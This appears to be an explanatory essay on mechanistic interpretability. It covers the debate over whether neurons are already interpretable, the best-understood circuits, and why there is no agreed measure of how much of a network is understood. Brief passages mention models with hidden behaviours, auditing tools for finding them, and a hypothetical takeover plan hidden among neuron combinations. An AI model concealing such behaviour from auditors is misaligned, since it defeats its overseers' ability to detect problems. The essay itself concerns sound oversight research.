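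Cammarata also takes back the car circuit, in which the network had seemed to store the car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing the feature for later use. This correction is more serious than the one about the V shape, because superposition is useful to a network only if a later part of the network can recover the feature. He writes that it was the only such circuit the group showed and the only one he ever saw, and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

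The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed hopeless, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design changes meant to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several, but they didn't pack unrelated things together.

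This is his best evidence, since superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will start to overlap unrelated features. But he decided for himself what counted as easy to interpret, and a redesigned network can't by itself show what the old one was doing. He also retrained the original design, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and says they had grown into neighbouring territory.

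*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) supports the opposite view. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original network, found curve detectors that no single neuron provided, and split some neurons with several meanings into simpler features. If neurons were already the network's natural units, an autoencoder should have found little to add. The new curve detectors are weaker evidence than the split neurons, which are harder for Cammarata to explain. A curve's angle can take any value around a circle, so an autoencoder will readily add directions between the existing ones.

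### Recursive generalization

His alternative to superposition is a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's new responses branch off from its earlier ones during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but following the neuron through training would show how they are connected.

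Both explanations allow a neuron to respond to several things, but they differ on which things. With superposition, a network puts two features on the same neurons because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. Many other pairings would have worked almost as well, so a researcher can't learn anything about either feature from the pairing. With recursive generalization, the network treats the things as similar, so the grouping is informative and a researcher can study the neuron as it is.

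Training the same network several times from different random starting weights could help distinguish the two. Arbitrary packing should produce different odd pairs of meanings each time, while growth should produce similar families of meanings, or at least families with a traceable history. Neither outcome would be completely unambiguous, since chance also affects which meanings develop first, but it would be much better evidence than a list of neurons from a trained network.

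Cammarata first described this explanation in a subsection of the 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons, but he says people then forgot it. He admits that he contributed to both theories and that, until recently, he too had bet on superposition.

It also has a weakness. Almost any two things have something in common, so a determined researcher can always propose one more branch. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired for "pr" but also for strings of Base64, a code that looks like gibberish. He decoded the strings and found "pr" words. This was a real discovery because the link was exact and anyone can check it. A claim that two topics share a mood or a theme would be much harder to test, and also much easier to make.

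### What the percentages count

Press reports of the essay cite a very low figure from 2023 alongside two high ones from 2026. The low figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to guess how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of other passages. The project scored the description by how well these guesses matched the neuron's actual activations.

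| Share of units | Model | Units counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons, out of 307,200 | The OpenAI project's most generous measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 1.7% and the 70% describe the same model, and the sample of 500 neurons is large enough that chance would move the 70% by only about four points either way. But the two standards measure different things. A neuron might fire at strength 10 on ten words in a thousand, always for one clear reason, and at strength 3 on 400 others for no reason anyone can state. A description that perfectly predicts the strong firings, and silence everywhere else, has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the neuron's real activity. The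 neuron would therefore count as badly explained under a test of predictive accuracy, even though an auditor looking for its main job would call it clean.

The count also depends on the tools. Cammarata mentions a neuron associated with the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions, when it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding words. Better tools probably explain part of the rise since 2023, but nobody can say how much is due to them rather than to a more lenient standard without applying both standards to the same neurons.

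The 90% changes the model and the unit as well. Neurons in many recent language models multiply two quantities:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

Here x is the input, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero when its input is very negative. The first factor works as a gate and the second can have either sign, so the neuron can fire strongly in a positive or negative direction, called its two poles. The audit counts poles separately, so a neuron with one job at each pole can pass as two clean units even if the jobs are unrelated. If each pole had a 90% chance of having a single main job, independently of the other, only 81% of neurons would pass at both poles. The audit classified about another 7% of poles as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood.

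Cammarata warns in a note that the figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as a single thing. He kept it because early reviewers wanted a rough number. Older results justify his caution, since they varied just as much. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers judged neurons in ordinary language models by their strongest activations and called about a third of them readable. A year later, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric. The two studies used different rubrics as well as different models.

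### What later tests found

The technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each word or word fragment to a few of many small blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would mean giving the correct next word about 6% less probability.

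This matters because in SoLU, Anthropic's attempt to build readable neurons, the weak activations often meant something different from the strong ones. Tigges and colleagues can answer that weak activations contribute little to what the model does. They found that most neurons had either one kind of computational role or one that was far more important than the rest. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text will usually be about something else entirely. In a harder test, which covered only strong activations, the judge predicted a neuron's activity word by word, and its predictions undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.

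The paper's claims are more restrained than the essay's. It says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that neurons have a few roles each rather than a single meaning. It also belongs to a line of research that began before Cammarata's essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and had traced circuits through them directly.

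In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, questions about a password-cracking tool and questions about the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote autoencoders, so its own researchers' support for returning to neurons carries some weight.

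The practical complaint against autoencoders still applies when researchers read neurons instead. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods and help an auditor find hidden behaviours. But neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also done better in DeepMind's test.

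The most direct challenge came on 28 November from a pseudonymous group. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% limit on added loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

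inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves out a block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the text before they saw it. This was the group's first post on the site, and it had not yet tested the 90% claim. Its count still shows that "sparse" and "few" are different things. A reader with 286,000 clearly labelled parts to consider for one word has a readable list and no explanation.

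### Nanda's objections

Nanda had made a related point soon after the essay appeared. Hindustan Times reports his worry that people may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that their understanding is complete. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless on its own but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and labels for individual neurons don't identify which pairs matter.

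Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as filled-in words do in a crossword, and he expects AI agents to do most of the work. He may be right, but a network, unlike a crossword, has no agreed solution to check against. For the car circuit, he could at least look for a later neuron that read the combination. The dispute is over how hard it would be to do the same for every combination in a large model.

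According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda also thought that the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, by contrast, thought it might be remembered as a major moment in science. Nanda's criticism of the definition is fair to the essay but less fair to the technical paper, which uses tests of prediction instead of judgements about meaning. Whether his larger judgement is right depends on what one wanted from interpretability. Cleaner neurons change little for someone who had already given up on complete understanding and was content with probes, but not having to train a second model first would help considerably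 if the goal is still to understand the whole network.

### A problem chosen from a few examples

The case for superposition rested partly on the 2016 work on word senses and on the toy models, neither of which depends on how anyone interprets the cat-and-car neuron. The early examples persuaded people that trained networks pack unrelated features into their neurons on a large scale, and that neurons were therefore the wrong place to look. That inference was weak, but it determined what many people worked on from 2023 to 2025.

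The mistake, if it was one, was easy to catch, since the neuron's images were on a public website and the rival explanation had been in print since 2021. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network. "Zoom In" had offered such hours as a reason to trust its authors. They seem to have learned a great deal about the network's neurons in that time, but also to have grown so used to one interpretation that they stopped testing it. Newcomers learned the interpretation along with the example and had little reason to recheck it when there were new models to study.

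This doesn't mean the field should have stayed with neurons. Cammarata reads them with AI agents that did not exist in 2020, in models that are better built than InceptionV1. A group that had kept inspecting neurons by hand might have been right about them and still made no progress. Researchers also learned from the work on dictionaries to switch features off and measure the effect, and the neuron papers now support their claims the same way.

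The new reading arose much as the old one did, with a few people looking closely at examples and one of them writing a persuasive essay. He also works for Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February and which would gain if networks proved easy to read. The response has been quicker this time. Within seven weeks, people outside the company had published experiments that supported part of the claim and qualified another part. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study of the 90% figure. The study would be most informative if the labellers judged neurons, autoencoder features and random directions side by side, without knowing which was which, and decided beforehand when several meanings count as one.

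## How much of a neural network has been reverse engineered?

The circuits program aimed to recover the algorithms that networks run, and labeling neurons or features was only a means to that end. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* states the goal in its strongest form: a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. In his 2020 slides, Olah challenged researchers to fully understand just one network. He thought a single success, even one that took immense effort, would profoundly change the discussion about neural networks. He suggested InceptionV1, though he did not know how to define success formally. Nobody appears to have met this challenge for a network of that size. Partial successes range from rebuilding a few neurons by hand to tracing, in outline, how a commercial model produces single answers.

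### Ten curve detectors, rebuilt by hand

The most complete result concerns ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. According to *Curve Detectors*, Olah's group expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them.

The network detects curves in stages. The earliest layers detect short edges, later layers join the edges into lines and small curves, and layer mixed3b joins those into larger curves. Olah and colleagues showed how the last stage works. When a small-curve detector and a large-curve detector have the same angle, the positive weights between them form a curve. The large-curve detector therefore responds to small curves that line up with its own arc at each point. Small curves that bend the opposite way have negative weights at those points and lower its activation. A detector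 at another angle has the same pattern of weights, rotated.

To test this account, Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers without copying any from the trained network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) tested both networks on drawn curves of many sizes and angles, and the artificial detectors responded roughly as the natural ones did. The artificial detectors handled changes in colour and texture less well. Nanda called the work a gold standard in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. The praise seems fair, since a program based on a mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have detected curves at all.

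The circuit's 50,000 or so parameters are roughly 1% of the several million in InceptionV1. Even for one of its neurons, it is hard to say how much of the activity the explanation covers. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The group estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. Some of the rest probably came from curves too, because a closer look revealed faint ones in many images he had marked as unrelated. By then he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could not always tell whether a curve was really there. Detecting curves therefore explains somewhere between half and nearly all of the neuron's activity.

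The group's account also missed some features. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of angles they cover, and the group thought that neurons tuned to two angles at once helped to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes additional detectors that fill such gaps. If researchers missed features so similar to the best-studied family of neurons, they have probably missed many more in less familiar parts of the network.

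### How an induction head continues a pattern

The best-understood circuit in language models is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At each position, the first head records the previous word, so the position of "sat" stores the fact that "cat" came before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head attends to the position whose recorded word matches the current one. It copies the word at that position, "sat", which makes "sat" more likely to come next. The same steps then produce "on", "the" and "mat".

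The head that searches and copies is the induction head. It has to be in a later layer than the first head because it uses the first head's output. This is why induction heads appear in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

The pair of attention heads follows a general rule, so it also works on random text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this to define induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They gave models a random sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) and then repeated it. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made that token a more likely prediction. They tested behaviour because reading the mechanism from the weights is much harder in a large model. However, a head can pass this test while also doing other things.

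Olsson and colleagues then asked whether these heads cause most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by subtracting the average loss on the 50th token from the average loss on the 500th. If those losses were 3.0 and 2.6, the score would be −0.4. They studied 34 models throughout training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times.

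Early in training, models with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads and, at the same time, gained most of their in-context learning ability. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning appeared. Disabling the heads in small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models made only of attention heads. For small models that also have layers of neurons, they had strong causal evidence that the heads contribute, but only medium evidence that the heads account for most of it. For large models, the evidence that the heads account for most of it was correlational, so something else that forms at the same point in training could be responsible. They called the overall case circumstantial.

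Later experiments extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences of tokens. Disabling the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance, though much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little or no difference. But artificial sequences lack most of what makes ordinary text predictable, so these results don't show how much models depend on induction heads to predict ordinary text.

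In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explained how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. They proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and found that three of these account for how an induction head forms. The time it takes to form grows with the square of the text's length. This is close to a full theory of one mechanism, but in a network simplified for the purpose.

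### Choosing a name in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues (2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, also made of attention heads, that completes sentences such as one in which John gives the milk to Mary. The task is called indirect object identification because the model must predict "Mary", the indirect object. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". The final heads attend to the remaining name and copy it. Induction heads, a mechanism first found in toy models, help detect the repetition and are thus part of a larger circuit in a general-purpose model.

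Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, swapping activations between prompts to see which attention heads affected it. Their circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. When they held the other heads at average values, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads that had contributed little until then partly replaced them. This is a bigger problem than the missing 13%, because a description of how the circuit normally works was not enough to predict what the model would do after an edit, which was the test "Zoom In" had emphasized. A few heads made the right answer less likely, for unclear reasons. The account also explains less than the one for curves, because it gives each head a role on only one family of sentences, whereas Olah's group could say what most of the important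 weights were doing on any image.

### Following one prompt through Claude

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, is far too large to test part by part. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) instead used attribution graphs, a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al.) had developed on an 18-layer model. Researchers train a second network to imitate the model's layers of neurons using features that are rarely active and often interpretable. The second network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later ones, remove the weak connections, and group features with related meanings.

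In one example, Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside these two steps. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Because this test used the original model, it is good evidence that Claude uses the middle step of identifying the state.

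"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude can plan a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude activated features for "rabbit" before starting the second line, then ended that line with the word. The paper reports planned words in about half of the poems examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement network used to study it may have lacked the right features.

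Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they describe a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and the examples they chose to publish were successes. When Anthropic announced the research, it claimed only to shed light on "a part of" what happens when Claude responds.

Some of the gaps come from the method. The replacement model does not reproduce the original model's activations exactly, so each graph includes error nodes for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given. A graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head moved it there. Each graph also describes only one prompt, whereas the weights behind the 2020 car detector apply to every picture.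 Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

### Networks that people can read more easily

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, pointed out that attribution graphs are clean only for single prompts, because the connections between features are noisy across all prompts together. At OpenAI, they tried changing the network itself by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with very few connections for a researcher to follow.

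They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network held at average values. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Performance dropped severely when they deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks.

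In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it makes the model output the matching mark. The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the whole network, so the explanation leaves out most of what they are connected to.

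Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over the text so far. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the model treats an average above 0.15 as a list inside a list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes the nested list with two brackets. In a longer nested list, two in 20 tokens give 0.1, so the model wrongly uses only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests they use a similar method.

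The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues could not yet keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. They chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and interpreted them by hand. They doubted that anyone could easily have traced two of the three without knowing the task in advance.

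Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks to translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. If this works on larger models, researchers could use a readable sparse model to study an efficient dense one, but the results are preliminary. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

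A 2026 study asked how many of the surviving weights a person can understand one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. One such rule might be "the word after an opening quotation mark". They scored each rule as follows:

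score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Recovery is the share of the increase in loss from removing a weight that is undone by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share undone by restoring it everywhere else. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.8. A rule needed a score of at least 0.75 and could cover no more than half the text, because otherwise a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

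In the strictest test, on text not used to write the rules, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model and only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparsity helps, but 15% is low for a network that OpenAI designed to be readable. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Why there is no agreed percentage

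About 99% of the weights in OpenAI's sparse model are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave these out of their percentages, but one could argue that zero weights are already understood because they do nothing. Including them would raise the share of understood weights from 15% to more than 99% without adding any knowledge about the network.

How much of a network counts as reverse engineered also depends on the standard of proof. When the researchers tested each rule on the text that had inspired it, 37% of the sparse model's nonzero weights passed, and 12% of the dense model's did, though that model later scored 0.4%. Other studies measure different things.

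| Measure | What it compares | Reported example | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | A layer's real activations with rebuilt ones | At least 65% of the variation in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | A small missing part that matters a great deal |
| Loss recovered | The model's predictions with and without a substitute for some part | 73% of the restorable damage from removing neurons, in Tigges and colleagues' test | Mistakes on rare inputs |
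| Share of neurons labelled | Neurons with a known meaning and all neurons | About 30% of InceptionV1 in 2020 | Weak activations and unexplained connections |
| Share of behaviours traced | Successful explanations and attempts | About a quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Easy prompts and partial explanations |

Reconstruction error weights each part of an activation by its size, regardless of how much it affects the network's output. If a decision depends on a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation, a dictionary could reconstruct the other 99% and miss the information that determines the decision.

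Loss recovered avoids this by running the model with the rebuilt activations. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with a layer removed is 8.0, and the loss with a rebuilt layer is 3.25. Then

loss recovered = (8.0 − 3.25) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 95%.

Another researcher might hold the layer at its average value instead of removing it. If this gives a loss of only 5.0, the same rebuilt layer recovers 87.5% of the loss. Rare behaviour barely affects either figure. If an explanation omits behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens, and this raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. A perfect score is also possible without any understanding, since an exact copy of the activations has no reconstruction error and recovers all of the loss.

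The number of labelled neurons is a partial measure of what people know about a network. In 2020, Olah reported that his group understood about 80% of the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers and about 30% of those in the whole network. But labels can omit how neurons work together, and the count depends on how strict the standard for understanding is, as do Cammarata's figures for recent language models.

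Counting the behaviours that researchers can explain is closest to what a user of the model would want to know, but nobody has a list of everything a language model does. So explaining a quarter of the prompts that some researchers tried doesn't mean explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour. That fraction could rise because the tools improved or because the researchers got better at choosing prompts.

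It is hard to combine scores for separate parts into a score for the whole network. If an explanation of each layer preserved 95% of what mattered, and the errors multiplied, an explanation of 18 layers would preserve about 40%. Goh's 2019 standard requires a readable version of the network that can replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. This standard would settle many of these arguments because it tests all the parts together, but none of these circuits meets it for a whole network.

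### Features that nobody has seen

In 2020, Olah was already worried that researchers were missing features. He asked in his slides whether networks contain "hidden features" that go unnoticed because each is only a small part of many neurons. Sparse autoencoders later revealed many features of this kind, but he still expected others, which he described in 2024 as "dark matter."

Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features. Amodei did not explain how he estimated a billion, and the number depends on what counts as one feature.

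Rare features are especially hard to find. Anthropic trained its 2023 autoencoders on 8 billion samples. A feature active once in a billion samples would appear about eight times, so learning it would barely reduce an autoencoder's loss. But a model might use such a feature in a situation that developers never tested. More data would help, though even rarer features would remain hard to find.

Error nodes show how much of the computation on a prompt the known features miss, but not what that missing part is. It could be undiscovered features, inaccurate versions of known ones, or something not made of features.

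Size is probably not the only obstacle, since Anthropic's team also failed to explain small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The team suggested on the Transformer Circuits Thread that superposition might be the cause, or that small networks might lack clean concepts.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal requires less than complete reverse engineering, much as a doctor can find a tumour without being able to explain the whole body, but it was still ambitious. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reliably diagnosing problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), but he wanted faster progress because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

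He did not define "reliably" or "most", or say which problems counted. The closest thing to a test since then is the audit of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The AI agents in that audit did best with tools that only queried a model without examining its internals, so interpretability was still far from reliable detection.

Interpretability has also made some progress. Shone and Dunlap used neurons in audits, and the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 dealt with a problem that nobody had planted. Tools like these could plausibly make interpretability a regular part of audits by 2027, but it seems unlikely that interpretability alone will find most problems in an advanced model by then.

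In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah wrote that the point of reverse engineering was to let auditors catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. Even success at this would be hard to prove. Researchers know what an auditor should find when they plant a problem in a model, but to show that a tool detects most unanticipated problems, they would have to know how many the model has.
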